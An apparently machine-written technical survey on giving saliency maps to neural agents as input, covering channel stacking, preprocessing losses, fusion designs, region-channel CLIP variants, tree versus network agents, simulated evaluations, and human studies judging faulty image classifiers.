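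Bhusal and colleagues tested faithfulness separately, by removing high-scoring pixels and measuring how much accuracy fell. On CIFAR-10, gradient maps scored 0.20 with ordinary training and 0.24 with adversarial training and smoothing, where higher is better. This is modest evidence that the clearer maps were no less faithful to their own models. But those models differ from the one that ordinary training produces, so the method can't be used to explain a classifier already in use. It also doesn't solve the score-shift problem, because anyone can still add the same function to every class score of the finished model without changing its probabilities.

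## Combining a saliency map with an image as input

A photograph and its saliency map are both arrays of numbers, so a program can join them into one array and give it to a second network. Chen and colleagues propose this encoding for agents that work with saliency maps. If the image has d × d pixels and c channels, and the map has k numbers per pixel, stacking them gives:

d × d × c image + d × d × k map → d × d × (c + k) input

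Adding a saliency map to a 224 × 224 colour photograph as a fourth channel gives an input of 200,704 numbers. Each pixel's score is at the same position as its colours, so the agent doesn't have to match scores to pixels.

### How many channels the map needs

Grad-CAM, occlusion and RISE give one number per position, so k is 1. Methods based on pixel gradients start with one number each for red, green and blue, so k is 3 if the researcher keeps them all.

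Including a saliency map for every class adds one channel per class to the image's three color channels. The input has 13 channels for a base model with ten classes and 1,003 for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, where computing the gradients takes 1,000 backward passes per photograph. Including maps only for the few highest-scoring classes requires fewer channels and backward passes, but the same channel may then explain "cat" in one photograph and "bus" in the next. Even a single map doesn't identify the class it explains, so the researcher has to fix a rule, such as always explaining the predicted class, or give the agent the class as well.

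Providing maps for several classes can also solve the score-shift problem. A function added to every class score changes the signed "cat" and "dog" gradient maps equally, so subtracting one map from the other removes it. The agent's first layer can do this subtraction with weights of 1 and −1, but only if it receives both maps.

### What preprocessing discards

Programs usually process a saliency map before anyone sees it. Several of the common steps are meant to make the heat map easier for people to read, but an agent can't recover the information these steps remove.

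Taking absolute values merges evidence for a class with evidence against it, since scores of 0.7 and −0.7 both become 0.7. An agent that had to recognize a randomized network from its Integrated Gradients maps would need the signs, because randomizing the network barely changes the outlines in the maps. If the agent requires non-negative inputs, the program can put the magnitudes of positive and negative scores in separate channels, which loses no information.

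Reducing three colours to one number also loses information. Suppose a pixel's gradient is 0.5 for red, −0.5 for green and 0 for blue. The largest absolute value is 0.5, but the sum is 0. The sum gives the effect of brightening all three colours equally, so it misses a pixel whose hue matters but whose brightness doesn't. Summing is still better for contribution methods such as Integrated Gradients, because the scores still add up to the change in the output.

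Gradients can be thousands of times smaller than pixel values, so the program usually has to rescale them before they can have much effect on the first layer. Dividing each map by its own largest absolute score makes a map that peaks at 0.002 look as strong as one that peaks at 2. Dividing every map by one constant, computed from the agent's training set, keeps that difference. But base models can differ in the size of their gradients, and an agent could learn to tell the models apart by gradient size alone. A researcher who wants to know whether the positions of the high scores are informative should therefore scale each map separately.

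Stretching each map so that its lowest score becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1 is riskier when scores can be positive or negative, because the same stretched value can mean evidence for the class in one map and evidence against it in another. For example, a stretched value of 0.5 stands for a score of 1 in a map that runs from −1 to 3, but a score of −1 in a map that runs from −3 to 1.

Smilkov and colleagues suggest capping extreme scores at the 99th percentile for heat maps. In a 224 × 224 map, this gives the top 500 or so pixels the same score, so the agent can no longer rank them. Taking log(1 + score) instead reduces extreme scores but keeps their order, turning scores of 1 and 50 into about 0.7 and 3.9.

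Stacking also requires the map to be as large as the image, so the program must enlarge a coarse map such as Grad-CAM's. Smooth interpolation can mislead the agent, because it gives 0 halfway between scores of 1 and −1, as if that part of the image didn't matter. But a more detailed map may not always be necessary. *Top-Down Saliency Detection Driven by Visual Classification* enlarged 10 × 10 maps to 299 × 299 for its classifier, and found that a finer grid did not make the maps match human gaze better.

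### Raw scores or a coloured picture

If the agent receives the coloured heat map that a person would see, each score reaches it as three numbers, none of which rises steadily with the score. In the common "jet" colour scheme, the red value is zero for roughly the lowest third of scores, then climbs to its maximum, and falls by half at the very top. A network can learn to undo this, but it needs training examples. Image files also usually store only 256 levels per channel, which rounds away small differences between scores.

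Laying the heat map over the photograph is worse, because different combinations of pixel and map values can give the same result. In an equal mix of a greyscale photograph and a greyscale map, a pixel of 200 with a map value of 100 becomes 150, and so does a pixel of 100 with a map value of 200. In *Describe Anything*, Lian, Ding and colleagues (2025) argue that marks drawn on the image itself can also blend into a complex scene, especially around small objects, and that they make the image unlike those the model learned from.

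An advantage of drawing on the image is that any network for colour photographs can accept the result. *From Structure to Synergy* (2026), a survey of models that take images and text, describes ViP-LLaVA, which blends a user's marks into the image and needs no extra modules. Blending is reasonable for an arrow or a circle, which only has to show a location, but it corrupts the values in a saliency map, which differ at every pixel.

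### Adding a channel to a pretrained network

Many agents start from a network that has already learned from photographs, and its first layer expects three channels. In ResNet-50, that layer has 64 filters of 7 × 7, so a fourth channel changes the number of weights as follows:

3 channels: 7 × 7 × 3 × 64 = 9,408

4 channels: 7 × 7 × 4 × 64 = 12,544

The 3,136 new weights are about 0.01% of the network's total. Each filter computes w·image + v·map, where w holds the old weights and v the new ones. If v starts at zero, the output is initially the same as before for any map.

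Suppose a filter outputs 0.8 at some position. With v at zero, it outputs 0.8 whatever the map contains. If training raises each of the filter's 49 new weights to 0.01, the output becomes 1.29 if the map is 1 throughout the window there, and stays at 0.8 if the map is 0 throughout it.

New weights that start at zero can still learn, because the update to each one depends on the map values it multiplies and the error signal passed back to the filter, which can both be nonzero. Random starting weights would add an arbitrary pattern to every filter's output that the later layers were not trained on.

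Starting the new weights at zero doesn't guarantee that the agent will learn to use the map. If the photograph alone is enough to answer the training questions, these weights may stay small. *Top-Down Saliency Detection Driven by Visual Classification* reports that publicly available networks, which had already learned to recognise dog breeds, tended to make little use of an added saliency channel. The paper therefore uses its own networks, pretrained on ImageNet without the dog classes. This is less of a problem when the answer can't be found from the photograph, for example when the agent must decide whether the base model was trained on wrong labels.

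### Four ways of combining

Stacking the image and the saliency map before the first layer is called early fusion. It preserves every number in both and keeps each saliency score aligned with its pixel. Each filter in the first layer only adds a weighted sum of the image to a weighted sum of the map, but the ReLU that follows lets the two interact. For example, if pixels and scores are all either 0 or 1, ReLU(pixel + score − 1) is 1 only where a bright pixel has a high score. The agent can therefore check in its first layer whether the map marks bright pixels, and later layers can do the same for larger patterns.

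In late fusion, the image and the map go through separate networks that join near the output. Chen and colleagues write that they used the stacked encoding for their dog-breed experiment, but the architecture they describe is late fusion. The photograph and the map each passed through a ResNet-50 and then a layer that reduced the result to 128 numbers. The agent then joined the two lists and passed them through two more layers to produce its answer.

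Late fusion lets each branch use a pretrained network, and the map doesn't have to be the same size as the image. But the agent can compare the map and the image only through their summaries. It might still learn that the map is brightest at the top left and that the dog's head is there too. It would have much more trouble telling whether the high scores follow the edge of an ear or lie just outside it.

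A third option is to use the map to modulate an inner layer, as *Saliency for Fine-grained Object Recognition in Domains with Scarce Training Data* does:

l̂(x, y, z) = l(x, y, z) × (ŝ(x, y) + 1)

Here l is the value of feature z at position (x, y), and ŝ is the saliency map after it passes through two convolutional layers of its own, which output values between 0 and 1. A feature with a value of 2 becomes 4 where ŝ is 1 and stays at 2 where ŝ is 0. Backpropagation multiplies the gradient by the same factor, so the network learns more from the marked regions. Without the added 1, a low score could erase the image's features.

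Modulation preserves the image well, but the agent can learn about the map only from its effect on image features. A feature of 0 stays at 0 whatever the map contains. This is acceptable if the map is meant to direct attention, but it works poorly for an agent that has to judge the map itself.

The last method multiplies the image by the map and gives the network only the product. A pixel of 200 with a score of 0.5 becomes 100, and so does a pixel of 100 with a score of 1. Black pixels stay black at any score. If the map is a mask, everything outside the marked region disappears, including surroundings that might have helped identify the object. The advantages are that the result is an ordinary three-channel image and that the agent can't use pixels the mask has removed.

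### Early experiments with four channels

The first experiments with these designs used maps from saliency detectors or eye trackers, not explanations of a classifier. In 2017, *Top-Down Saliency Detection Driven by Visual Classification* recorded where 12 people looked while trying to identify dog breeds in 9,861 photographs. The researchers then added the gaze maps as a fourth channel to two classifiers. The new weights started at random values and had a learning rate 50 times that of the old ones.

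| Input | VGG-19 | Inception |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph only | 43.4% | 67.1% |
| Photograph and gaze map | 47.2% | 68.4% |
| Photograph and map from a detector trained jointly with the classifier | 49.0% | 70.5% |

The test set had 928 photographs, so the 1.3-point gain from adding gaze maps to Inception means about 12 more correct answers. Joint training produced a larger gain, but that system also had a second deep network, which may account for part of the gain.

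In 2018, *Saliency for Fine-grained Object Recognition in Domains with Scarce Training Data* compared early fusion with modulation, which it calls delayed fusion. It used AlexNet, an older convolutional network, to identify 102 kinds of flower. AlexNet alone had an average accuracy of 68.5% across ten amounts of training data, from one photograph per class to all those available. Adding a saliency detector's map as a fourth input channel lowered the average to 56.7%, while modulating the second layer raised it to 70.5%. Modulating the fourth or fifth layer gave slightly lower accuracy than AlexNet alone.

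The early-fusion network's starting weights may explain its poor results, which would make them weaker evidence against early fusion than they appear. The network had to learn its first layer from scratch, and the researchers think this is what hurt it. It did worst with one photograph per class, scoring 19.3% compared with 31.8% for AlexNet alone. With all the data, it came within about 4 points of AlexNet. The researchers did not test a network that kept its pretrained colour weights and started the new ones at zero.

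Two controls tested whether modulation helped only because it added layers. The network averaged 62.7% with an all-white map and 63.4% with a map that always marked the centre, both well below AlexNet alone. The gain therefore depended on the maps' content. Maps from SALICON, a stronger detector, raised the average to 72.7%.

*Hallucinating Saliency Maps for Fine-Grained Image Classification for Limited Data Domains* later replaced the supplied map with one that the network learned to produce from the photograph. The average was 72.6%, almost the same as with SALICON's maps. This makes sense because a detector computes its map from the photograph alone, so the classifier could in principle extract the same information from the photograph. An explanation also depends on the base model, so it can give an agent information that the photograph lacks.

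### Models with a region channel

Newer systems have made the extra channel work on a much larger scale, usually with masks that a person or a segmentation program supplies to show the model which region to consider. In *Alpha-CLIP*, Sun, Fang and colleagues (2023) added such a channel to CLIP, a model that matches images with text and can classify a photograph by comparing it with a description of each class. They added a convolution alongside the one that processes the colours, started its weights at zero, and trained the model on millions of pairs of marked regions and captions. In a tenth of the examples, the mask covered the whole image so that the model would still work without a marked region.

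Sun and colleagues tested the model on ImageNet-S, which has 919 ImageNet classes with hand-drawn object masks. With the larger of two CLIP versions, accuracy rose from 73.5% to 77.4% with the object's mask and to 75.6% with a rectangle around the object. With the whole image marked, accuracy was 73.4%, so adding the channel barely lowered accuracy when it didn't single out a region.

Training the smaller version of CLIP on the same data without the new channel improved its accuracy by only 0.04 points, so the mask was responsible for the gain. But when Sun and colleagues included the channel and kept all the transformer blocks frozen, accuracy fell to 63.6%, below the original 66.5%. With every block trainable, it reached 68.3%. An extra channel in the first layer therefore helps little unless the later layers are also trained.

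Dinh-Duc, Dinh and colleagues (2026), in *LAS-CLIP*, avoid retraining CLIP by using the mask to change its attention. In each of the last three layers, a small added network computes a bias A from the mask and the current contents of the patches:

attention weights = softmax(QKᵀ/√d + A)

QKᵀ/√d is the model's usual measure of how relevant patches are to one another. If two patches have equal scores, each gets half of the attention. Adding a bias of 1 to the marked patch's score changes the split to 73% and 27%. A multiplier starts at zero, so the model initially behaves like the original CLIP. The added network has at most about 145,000 weights, and Dinh-Duc and colleagues trained it on 100,000 examples in a few hours, using two modest graphics processors.

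The same test gives a direct comparison of ways to indicate a region:

| How the model receives the region | Smaller CLIP | Larger CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| No region (original CLIP) | 66.5% | 73.5% |
| One colour in place of the background | 57.9% | 63.5% |
| Red circle on the image | 65.4% | 73.4% |
| Final attention step limited to the region | 67.9% | 77.0% |
| Extra channel (Alpha-CLIP) | 68.9% | 77.4% |
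| Learned attention bias (LAS-CLIP) | 69.9% | 77.6% |

Removing the background was the only method that seriously hurt performance. Sun and colleagues found a similar effect when they classified cropped objects from COCO, another photo collection. Blanking the background lowered the larger CLIP's accuracy from 67.7% to 54.4%. The loss may come partly from the missing context and partly from how unnatural an object looks on a plain background.

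Limiting the final attention step needed no training, and on the larger model it gave about nine tenths of Alpha-CLIP's gain. However, it works only when a system uses CLIP's single summary of the image, and many systems that generate text use the full grid of features. All the gains in the table depend on masks that mark the object named in the label. If a photograph shows a dog and a ball, a mask marking the dog removes "ball" as a likely wrong answer.

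Other researchers have used the same kind of channel in more specialised models. *SonoCLIP* (2026) adds one to a CLIP model for fetal ultrasound, to mark parts of the anatomy. Lian and colleagues built a model that describes a marked region in detail. Its mask layer also starts by outputting zeros. On their benchmark, which checks descriptions for correct and incorrect details, the model scored 67.3%, compared with 61.5% for OpenAI's GPT-4o.

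The mask layer was only part of the reason. Lian and colleagues' model scored 48.7% with only the full image, 65.4% with only an enlarged crop of the region and its surroundings, and 67.3% with both. Shrinking a photograph to fit a model's input removes detail from small objects, and a mask can't restore it.

Crops have their own weakness, which is that they remove context that may be needed to identify an object. *Grasp Any Region* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a frog-shaped slipper that looks like a real frog without the bedroom around it. Their model encodes the whole image together with the mask before extracting the region's features, so those features also reflect the surroundings. It scored 67.9% on Lian and colleagues' benchmark. Wang and colleagues measured 64.5% for the earlier model, but Lian and colleagues reported 67.3%, which would reduce the difference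 to 0.6 points.

None of these systems received an explanation of another model, and a saliency map might not work in the same channel. Alpha-CLIP's training masks contained only zeros and ones, and Sun and colleagues report that the model doesn't handle values in between. Thresholding a saliency map would turn it into such a mask but discard the ranking of the pixels. Using the graded scores would require training on graded maps.

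A model that has learned to follow accurate masks may rely on them too much. Dinh-Duc and colleagues tested LAS-CLIP and Alpha-CLIP with deliberately bad masks. When the masks were much too large or in the wrong place, LAS-CLIP's accuracy held up better than Alpha-CLIP's, by up to 2 percentage points. When the masks were too small, the two did about equally well. In a few examples with a mask over the wrong object, LAS-CLIP's attention stayed closer to the object named in the text.

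That is useful in a classifier, which should still recognise the dog when the mask is wrong. It could be a drawback in an agent that has to find faults in a base model, because a map that marks the wrong object may be the best evidence of a fault.

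## Why the agent is usually a neural network

Chen and colleagues write that saliency maps "will most likely require a neural network-based agent architecture". This is practical advice, and they report no experiments on images that compare a neural network with any other kind of agent. A large enough decision tree can also represent any rule about the stored values of an image and its map, so a neural network isn't strictly necessary. The case for using one depends on how many examples each kind of agent needs to learn the rule.

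### Trees work well on tables

For a table with d features, an explanation for one row usually gives each feature one score. The agent can receive the features and scores as a list of 2d numbers in which each position always has the same meaning. This suits decision trees, which compare one number at a time with a threshold.

In one of Chen and colleagues' experiments, the base model predicted the price of a piece of furniture from its height and length. The agent had to say whether the price would rise if the length increased. Chen and colleagues first used a small neural network as the agent and then replaced it with LightGBM, a program that adds up the outputs of many decision trees. The table gives the accuracy of both agents by number of training examples:

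| Agent and explanation | 4 | 16 | 64 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, LIME | 92.9% | 94.5% | 98.8% | 99.2% | 99.7% |
| LightGBM, LIME | 48% | 48% | 99.6% | 99.6% | 99% |
| Neural network, SHAP | 56.3% | 52.5% | 55.3% | 57.3% | 64.9% |
| LightGBM, SHAP | 48% | 48% | 47% | 52% | 58% |

Given enough data, both agents perform much better with LIME. LIME fits a linear model around one piece of furniture, so the sign of its score for length nearly always gives the answer, and a decision tree can use that sign with a single split.

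A LightGBM setting may be why the neural network seems to learn from far fewer examples. By default, LightGBM makes a split only if at least 20 training examples fall on each side. With 4 or 16 examples, it can't split at all and gives the same answer every time, which would explain why it scored exactly 48% with every explanation. If Chen and colleagues kept the default, we can't conclude much about trees in general from the first two columns.

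### What changes with an image

A photograph stacked with its saliency map contains 200,704 numbers. In a dense layer, every unit has its own weight for every input, so 100 units would need about 20 million weights. Chen and colleagues trained their agents on tables with at most 1,000 examples, which would be very few for fitting so many weights.

The input is hard to interpret as well as large. A score of 0.9 at one position means little unless the agent can determine whether the pixel there belongs to a dog or to the grass, which requires the neighbouring pixels. The dog may also be somewhere else in the next photograph, so the agent cannot assign a fixed meaning to each position.

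A simple task shows why this is hard for a tree. Suppose one pixel in the image is 1 and the rest are 0, one score in the map is 1 and the rest are 0, and the agent must predict whether the high score lies on the bright pixel. If both can be anywhere and half of the examples are matches, no single pixel or score predicts the answer. A tree normally chooses each split by how much it improves the prediction, so it has no basis for choosing the first one. It would also need separate splits for each of the 50,176 positions.

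A convolutional filter that covers one position at a time can apply the ReLU(pixel + score − 1) rule from early fusion, which gives 1 at a match and 0 everywhere else. Adding up the results across the image gives the answer, so the agent needs to learn only two weights and a constant. An agent trained on an example with a match in one corner also learns to recognise a match elsewhere. Real photographs require larger patterns, but the filters remain small. A layer of 100 filters, each covering 3 × 3 positions in four channels, has 3,600 weights, and stacking such layers lets the agent relate a score to a wider area.

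A dense neural network would have much the same trouble as the tree, because it has to learn the rule separately for each position. The advice is therefore better understood as advice to use a network that applies the same weights across the image, such as the convolutional network Chen and colleagues suggest.

Vision transformers also encode every patch with the same weights, so each saliency score stays with its pixels. Attention then compares patches, including distant ones. Alpha-CLIP shows that a pretrained transformer can learn to use a fourth channel. Transformers have less built-in preference for neighbouring pixels than convolutional networks, so an agent trained from scratch on few examples would probably do better with convolutions.

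Trees can still do well if the important region never moves. In Birchfield's experiment, the white square was always in the top-left corner. If half the gradient maps came from the network trained with the square and half from the other network, checking whether a map's brightest point fell in that corner would identify its source correctly about 98% of the time.

### Judging a model from many maps

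To answer a question about the base model as a whole, the agent receives a set of image-map pairs. Chen and colleagues use an architecture called Deep Sets for this:

answer = ρ(φ(pair 1) + φ(pair 2) + … + φ(pair S))

The network φ turns each pair into a short list of numbers, called a code. The agent adds up the codes, and a second network, ρ, computes the answer from the total. If φ produced a 1 for every map that marked a hospital's label on an X-ray and a 0 for every other map, the total would be the number of maps that marked the label. The order of the pairs doesn't matter, and the number of weights doesn't depend on the number of pairs. For images, φ can be a convolutional network, as it was in Chen and colleagues' dog-breed experiment.

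The benefit of larger sets is clearest in their experiment on a table of adults' incomes. In some of the datasets, they replaced the ages of some high earners with the average age, 38. The agent had to predict whether the base model had been trained on such data. With SHAP scores, its accuracy was 63.2% when it received data on one person at a time, 84.0% with 10 people and 99.8% with 100.

Chen and colleagues then joined the codes end to end instead of adding them. With 100 people per set, accuracy fell to 57.9%, and the agent needed 4.5 times as much training data to reach 99.5%. Each code had 100 numbers, so joining 100 of them gave ρ an input of 10,000 numbers. Its first layer of 100 units needed a million weights instead of 10,000. The agent also had to learn from examples that the order of the people didn't matter.

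They report low accuracy for LightGBM on these sets but give no figures. This supports using a neural network when the researcher doesn't know what to look for. A researcher who suspected the fault could have given the trees an extra column counting the people aged exactly 38, which might have been enough.

### Reading maps without a neural network

The same approach works for images if a researcher can reduce each map to a few useful numbers. *Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026) does this for classifiers of digestive diseases, using images in which the polyps have been outlined. One summary records whether the map's highest score lies inside the polyp. Another gives the share of the total score that lies inside it:

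share inside = Σ(A ⊙ M) / ΣA

Here A is the map without negative values, and M is a mask that is 1 inside the polyp and 0 outside. A third summary is the area shared by the polyp and the highest-scoring 20% of the image, divided by the total area the two cover. The study uses these numbers to evaluate maps, but a tree could take them as three columns of a table.

Such numbers are hard to interpret without the size of the polyp. If the polyp fills 15% of the image, a uniform map has a share of 0.15 inside it. If the polyp fills only 5%, the third summary can't exceed 0.25 even for a perfect map. So the tree would also need the polyp's area. Someone also has to outline the polyp, or use a segmentation program that is probably a neural network itself.

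A summary can also measure the wrong thing. The study first summarized a map by the share of its score inside the camera's field of view, but later dropped this measure because it showed only whether the map avoided dark borders and overlays.

A summary that ignores position works very well for at least one task. In *ML-LOO*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2019) tried to detect images that an attacker had subtly altered to change a classifier's answer. They set one pixel at a time to zero and recorded how far the probability of the predicted class fell. These scores were more spread out when the image had been altered, so a threshold on the gap between their 25th and 75th percentiles could detect many altered images.

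This failed for attacks that made the classifier very confident in the wrong answer. Yang and colleagues then measured the spread for units inside the network too, and combined the results with logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability. Against three common attacks on small images, this detector had a 95.8% to 100% chance of ranking a random altered image above a random normal one. It did less well when false alarms had to be rare. In the worst case, it caught only 7% of altered images at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

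Yang and colleagues also argue against neural detectors, because an attacker can alter an image to fool the classifier and the detector at once. A reviewer pointed out in *SoK* (2022), a study of explanations in computer security, that a simple threshold may be open to a similar attack. The study found that the spread could detect altered images, but only with a measure and threshold chosen for each dataset. This method didn't work with Integrated Gradients and wasn't suitable for images as large as ImageNet's.

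### Grouping maps to find faults

Another method, SpRAy, doesn't need labelled examples. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019), Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues computed LRP maps for many images of one class and grouped similar maps by spectral clustering, a standard statistical method. A person then looked at the groups. For photographs of horses, two of the four groups showed that a classifier relied on a source tag, a line of text on about a fifth of the photographs. For aeroplanes, the method showed that another classifier used the padding at the edges of the image, which the researchers had missed when they inspected the maps by hand.

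These faults are real and were found without a neural agent, but both were in roughly fixed places. The source tag produced separate groups for portrait and landscape photographs, probably because its position or shape changed when the program resized them.

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested how well SpRAy could label which images contained a misleading cue, using nine versions of five datasets. SpRAy worked best when the cue was the brightness of the background. It gave no usable labels for four versions, including both in which the cue was a person's gender. The test was demanding, since the rarest kinds of image often had only eight training examples, but it suggests that SpRAy works poorly on cues that have no simple, consistent appearance in the map.

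Part of the problem may be that SpRAy groups the maps without using the images. *Towards explainable classifiers using the counterfactual approach* (2020) found that groups based only on maps didn't separate the images well, and proposed grouping images and maps together. A neural agent is given both for the same reason.

### Vision-language models as readers

A pretrained vision-language model is also a neural network, but the user can describe the task in words instead of training an agent. In *LVLM-Aided Alignment of Task-Specific Vision Models*, Koebler, Kuhn and colleagues (2025) used such models to find misleading cues in medical images. One of their classifiers had learned to use hospital tags on knee X-rays. Their method keeps the positive scores of a saliency map and divides the image into regions around where they are concentrated. The vision-language model receives the original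 image, the coloured regions and an overlay of the two, along with the correct class and a short description of it. It then generates an explanation of whether each region is relevant, and a language model turns the explanation into a yes or no.

Koebler and colleagues checked how often the regions that the model called irrelevant contained part of a tag. The rate was 87% for GPT-4o, 100% for GPT-5 and 42% for the cheaper GPT-4o-mini. This measure doesn't count tags that the model missed. In a separate study of the knee and skin images, 18 people with a background in data science agreed with GPT-4o's choice of regions in 88% of cases.

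These figures reflect object recognition more than heat-map reading. The model saw where the regions were but not their individual scores. When Koebler and colleagues instead used regions from Segment Anything, which divides an image by its visible contents without a saliency map, GPT-4o's accuracy was again 87%. The saliency map did help later, when they retrained the classifier to ignore the irrelevant regions. Accuracy on its worst group of images rose by 16 percentage points with regions from the map and by 11 with regions from Segment Anything.

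Nguyen, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *A Novel Framework for Automated Explain Vision Model Using Vision-Language Models*, tested the reading of heat maps more directly. They scored Grad-CAM maps for 200 images from 0 to 5, according to how well the map fitted the predicted object, and asked two vision-language models to do the same. They showed each map either as a coloured overlay or as a masked photograph, with the low-scoring areas blacked out. They also checked whether the models' written explanations were acceptable:

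| Model and input | Correlation with people's scores | Acceptable explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, overlay | 0.41 | 54% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, masked photograph | 0.50 | 79% |
| GPT-4o-mini, overlay | 0.53 | 76% |
| GPT-4o-mini, masked photograph | 0.54 | 86% |

The average correlation between the people was 0.71. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the overlay's colours hide features of the object, which fits the improvement in Gemini's explanations. However, the masked photograph removes most of the difference between a moderately high score and a very high one. Raising the cutoff from 0.4 to 0.6 of the map's range, while also changing how sharply the mask faded, brought Gemini's correlation to 0.64, though on the same 200 images.

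They also tried to tell whole models apart. They trained 31 classifiers of cats and dogs, some of them on cat photographs marked with a red dot. For each classifier, they took 20 images and counted those that the classifier got wrong or that received a low score from the vision-language model. The correlation between this count and the type of training had a magnitude of 0.70. The method is like a very simple Deep Sets agent, which reduces each image to 0 or 1 and adds up the results. Because the count includes ordinary mistakes, it isn't clear how much of the correlation came from the maps.

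Both studies used models released in 2024 and 2025, and there seem to be no comparable measurements for models from 2026. But researchers already rely on this ability. For example, *CAuSE* (2025) has a multimodal model rank written explanations of a classifier by how well they match the classifier's prediction and a LIME map.

A pretrained model may also rely on its earlier training and make little use of the map. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) found this with text in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*. They asked language models to predict a classifier's answers, using examples on which the classifier was right half the time. Given only the task description and the class names, the language models matched more than 70% of its answers on several datasets, so they must have reproduced at least 40% of its mistakes. Adding explanations usually changed their predictions only slightly.

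Explanations can also have too much influence. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 multimodal models as judges of answers to questions about images. Plausible written explanations misled the models about as much, on average, as arguments designed to persuade. Heat maps may not have the same effect. A researcher can check how an agent uses them by swapping in maps from other photographs. If the agent's answers stay the same, it is probably answering from the photographs alone.

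## What trained agents and people learn from saliency maps

A neural network can take a saliency map as input, but the map may not contain the information needed to answer the question. Chen and colleagues trained agents to test whether explanations contain this information before paying people to look at them. They call this method SimEvals (simulated evaluations). A study with people can usually test only a few kinds of explanation, and researchers often pick the best-known ones.

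### How a simulated evaluation works

The researcher first chooses a dataset, a family of base models to train on it, and a rule that determines the right answer to each question. If the question is whether a base model learned from wrong labels, the right answer is yes for every model trained on labels the researcher scrambled.

A program then generates many examples, each of which pairs an observation with the right answer u:

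(x, E(x, f)) → u

Here x is the input, f is the base model and E(x, f) is the explanation of f at x. The observation can also include the model's prediction or leave out the explanation. The researcher trains a separate agent for each kind of observation, using some of the examples, then scores the agents on new examples and compares their accuracies.

Apart from sampling error, an agent's test accuracy is a lower limit on the accuracy the observation makes possible. If an agent is right 90% of the time, the observation contains enough information for 90% accuracy. An agent that does no better than guessing may have had too little information, too few examples or the wrong architecture. Chen and colleagues warn that an agent's accuracy isn't a prediction of how well people will do, and that small differences between agents may not hold for people.

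### Tests on tables

The clearest result comes from the furniture experiment, in which people and agents judged whether a piece's price would rise if its length increased. Chen and colleagues recruited 80 people online, 20 for each kind of information. Each person practised on 15 pieces of furniture, with feedback after every five, then answered 15 more questions without feedback. The agents had 1,000 training examples.

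| Information | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 99.7% | 69.4% |
| SHAP | 64.9% | 41.4% |
| Additive model | 63.5% | 45.7% |
| No explanation | 60.3% | 48.6% |

The additive model, a base model, adds up a separate curve for each feature, so each feature's share of the total is directly available. Among people, LIME's lead over the other three was statistically significant and the other three didn't differ significantly from one another, so the agents had identified the one explanation that helped people.

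SHAP did badly because its scores measure contribution, and this question is about sensitivity. Suppose length adds −(length − 12)² to the price, so the price peaks at 12. Lengths of 11 and 13 both add −1. The average over all lengths from 7 to 17 is about −8.3, so SHAP gives both lengths a score of about 7.3. But making the piece longer raises the price at 11 and lowers it at 13. LIME avoids this problem because its score is a local slope.

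An explanation can be good for one question and nearly useless for another. SHAP worked better than LIME in the experiment on missing ages, where people and agents had to judge whether someone had replaced some of the ages in the base model's training data with the average. People saw the scores for 1,000 rows as scatter plots. They were right 67.4% of the time with SHAP, 64.4% with the additive model, 48.0% with LIME and 40.7% with only the base model's predictions. The agents were right 100% of the time with either SHAP or the additive model, 75.9% with LIME and 67.3% with only the predictions.

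In the third experiment, the task was to predict the base model's output for a person in a table of incomes. The human results came from an earlier study by Hase and Bansal, in which participants were right 81.9% of the time with LIME and 70.7% without an explanation. The agents reached 100% with LIME and 88.7% without an explanation. The perfect score is less impressive because the LIME explanation included the prediction of LIME's linear model for that person. With only the linear model's weights, the agent reached 96.3%.

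### What a map can add

A program computes a saliency map from the image and the base model. An agent that already knows both could compute the map itself, so receiving it adds no information, although it may save a lot of work. An agent that has only the image can learn something about the model from the map:

P(u | x, f, E(x, f)) = P(u | x, f)

P(u | x, E(x, f)) can differ from P(u | x)

The first line also holds for methods that use random samples, such as SmoothGrad and LIME, because the samples are independent of the answer.

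If a model is linear, a single signed gradient map gives the agent all of its weights. When the class score is w·x for a colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, w has 150,528 weights. Each score gives the agent one equation, so without a map it would need scores for at least 150,528 photographs to work out all the weights. In a deep network, the gradient describes the model only near one photograph, so a map reveals far less, but it may still reveal more than one score does.

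A map is less useful if the agent can learn about the model in other ways. In the income experiment, every example came from the same base model, so the agent could learn how that model behaved from the training answers and reach 88.7% without any explanation. For the furniture question, Chen and colleagues trained 10,000 base models on different price functions and used each for only one example. With a single model, the agent could have memorised where the price peaks and ignored the explanations.

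Predictions can also make the map unnecessary for telling a sound classifier from a faulty one. Suppose a sound classifier of ten dog breeds is right 90% of the time, and one trained on scrambled labels is right 10% of the time. An agent that knows the breeds can tell the two apart with 90% accuracy from one prediction, and with 97% accuracy from the majority of three predictions.

Maps are more useful when a model gives the right answers for the wrong reasons. If every beagle in the training set stood in a canyon, the classifier might recognise the canyon instead of the dog. Its predictions would look fine on similar photographs, but the map could show that it was using the background.

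### People judging faulty classifiers

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, tested both kinds of fault on 54 people, most of whom had some experience with machine learning. Participants acted as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. They saw photographs of four dog breeds at a time, each with the classifier's prediction and a saliency map, then rated whether the classifier was ready to sell, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"), and gave a reason.

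The base model was a ResNet-50 that recognised ten breeds. Besides a normal version, the participants judged four faulty conditions:

- The output layer had random weights.
- The classifier had learned from scrambled labels.
- Each breed had its own background in the training photographs, such as a canyon for beagles and snow for Great Pyrenees.
- A normal classifier received photographs of breeds it had never learned.

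The maps came from the plain gradient, SmoothGrad or Integrated Gradients. The table gives the median ratings that the study reports for three of the conditions, with the average in brackets where it gives one:

| Classifier | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4 (3.88) | 4 (3.77) | 3 (2.81) |
| One background per breed | 2 (2.35) | 2 (1.98) | 3 (3.05) |
| Scrambled labels | 1 | 2 (1.31) | 1 (1.94) |

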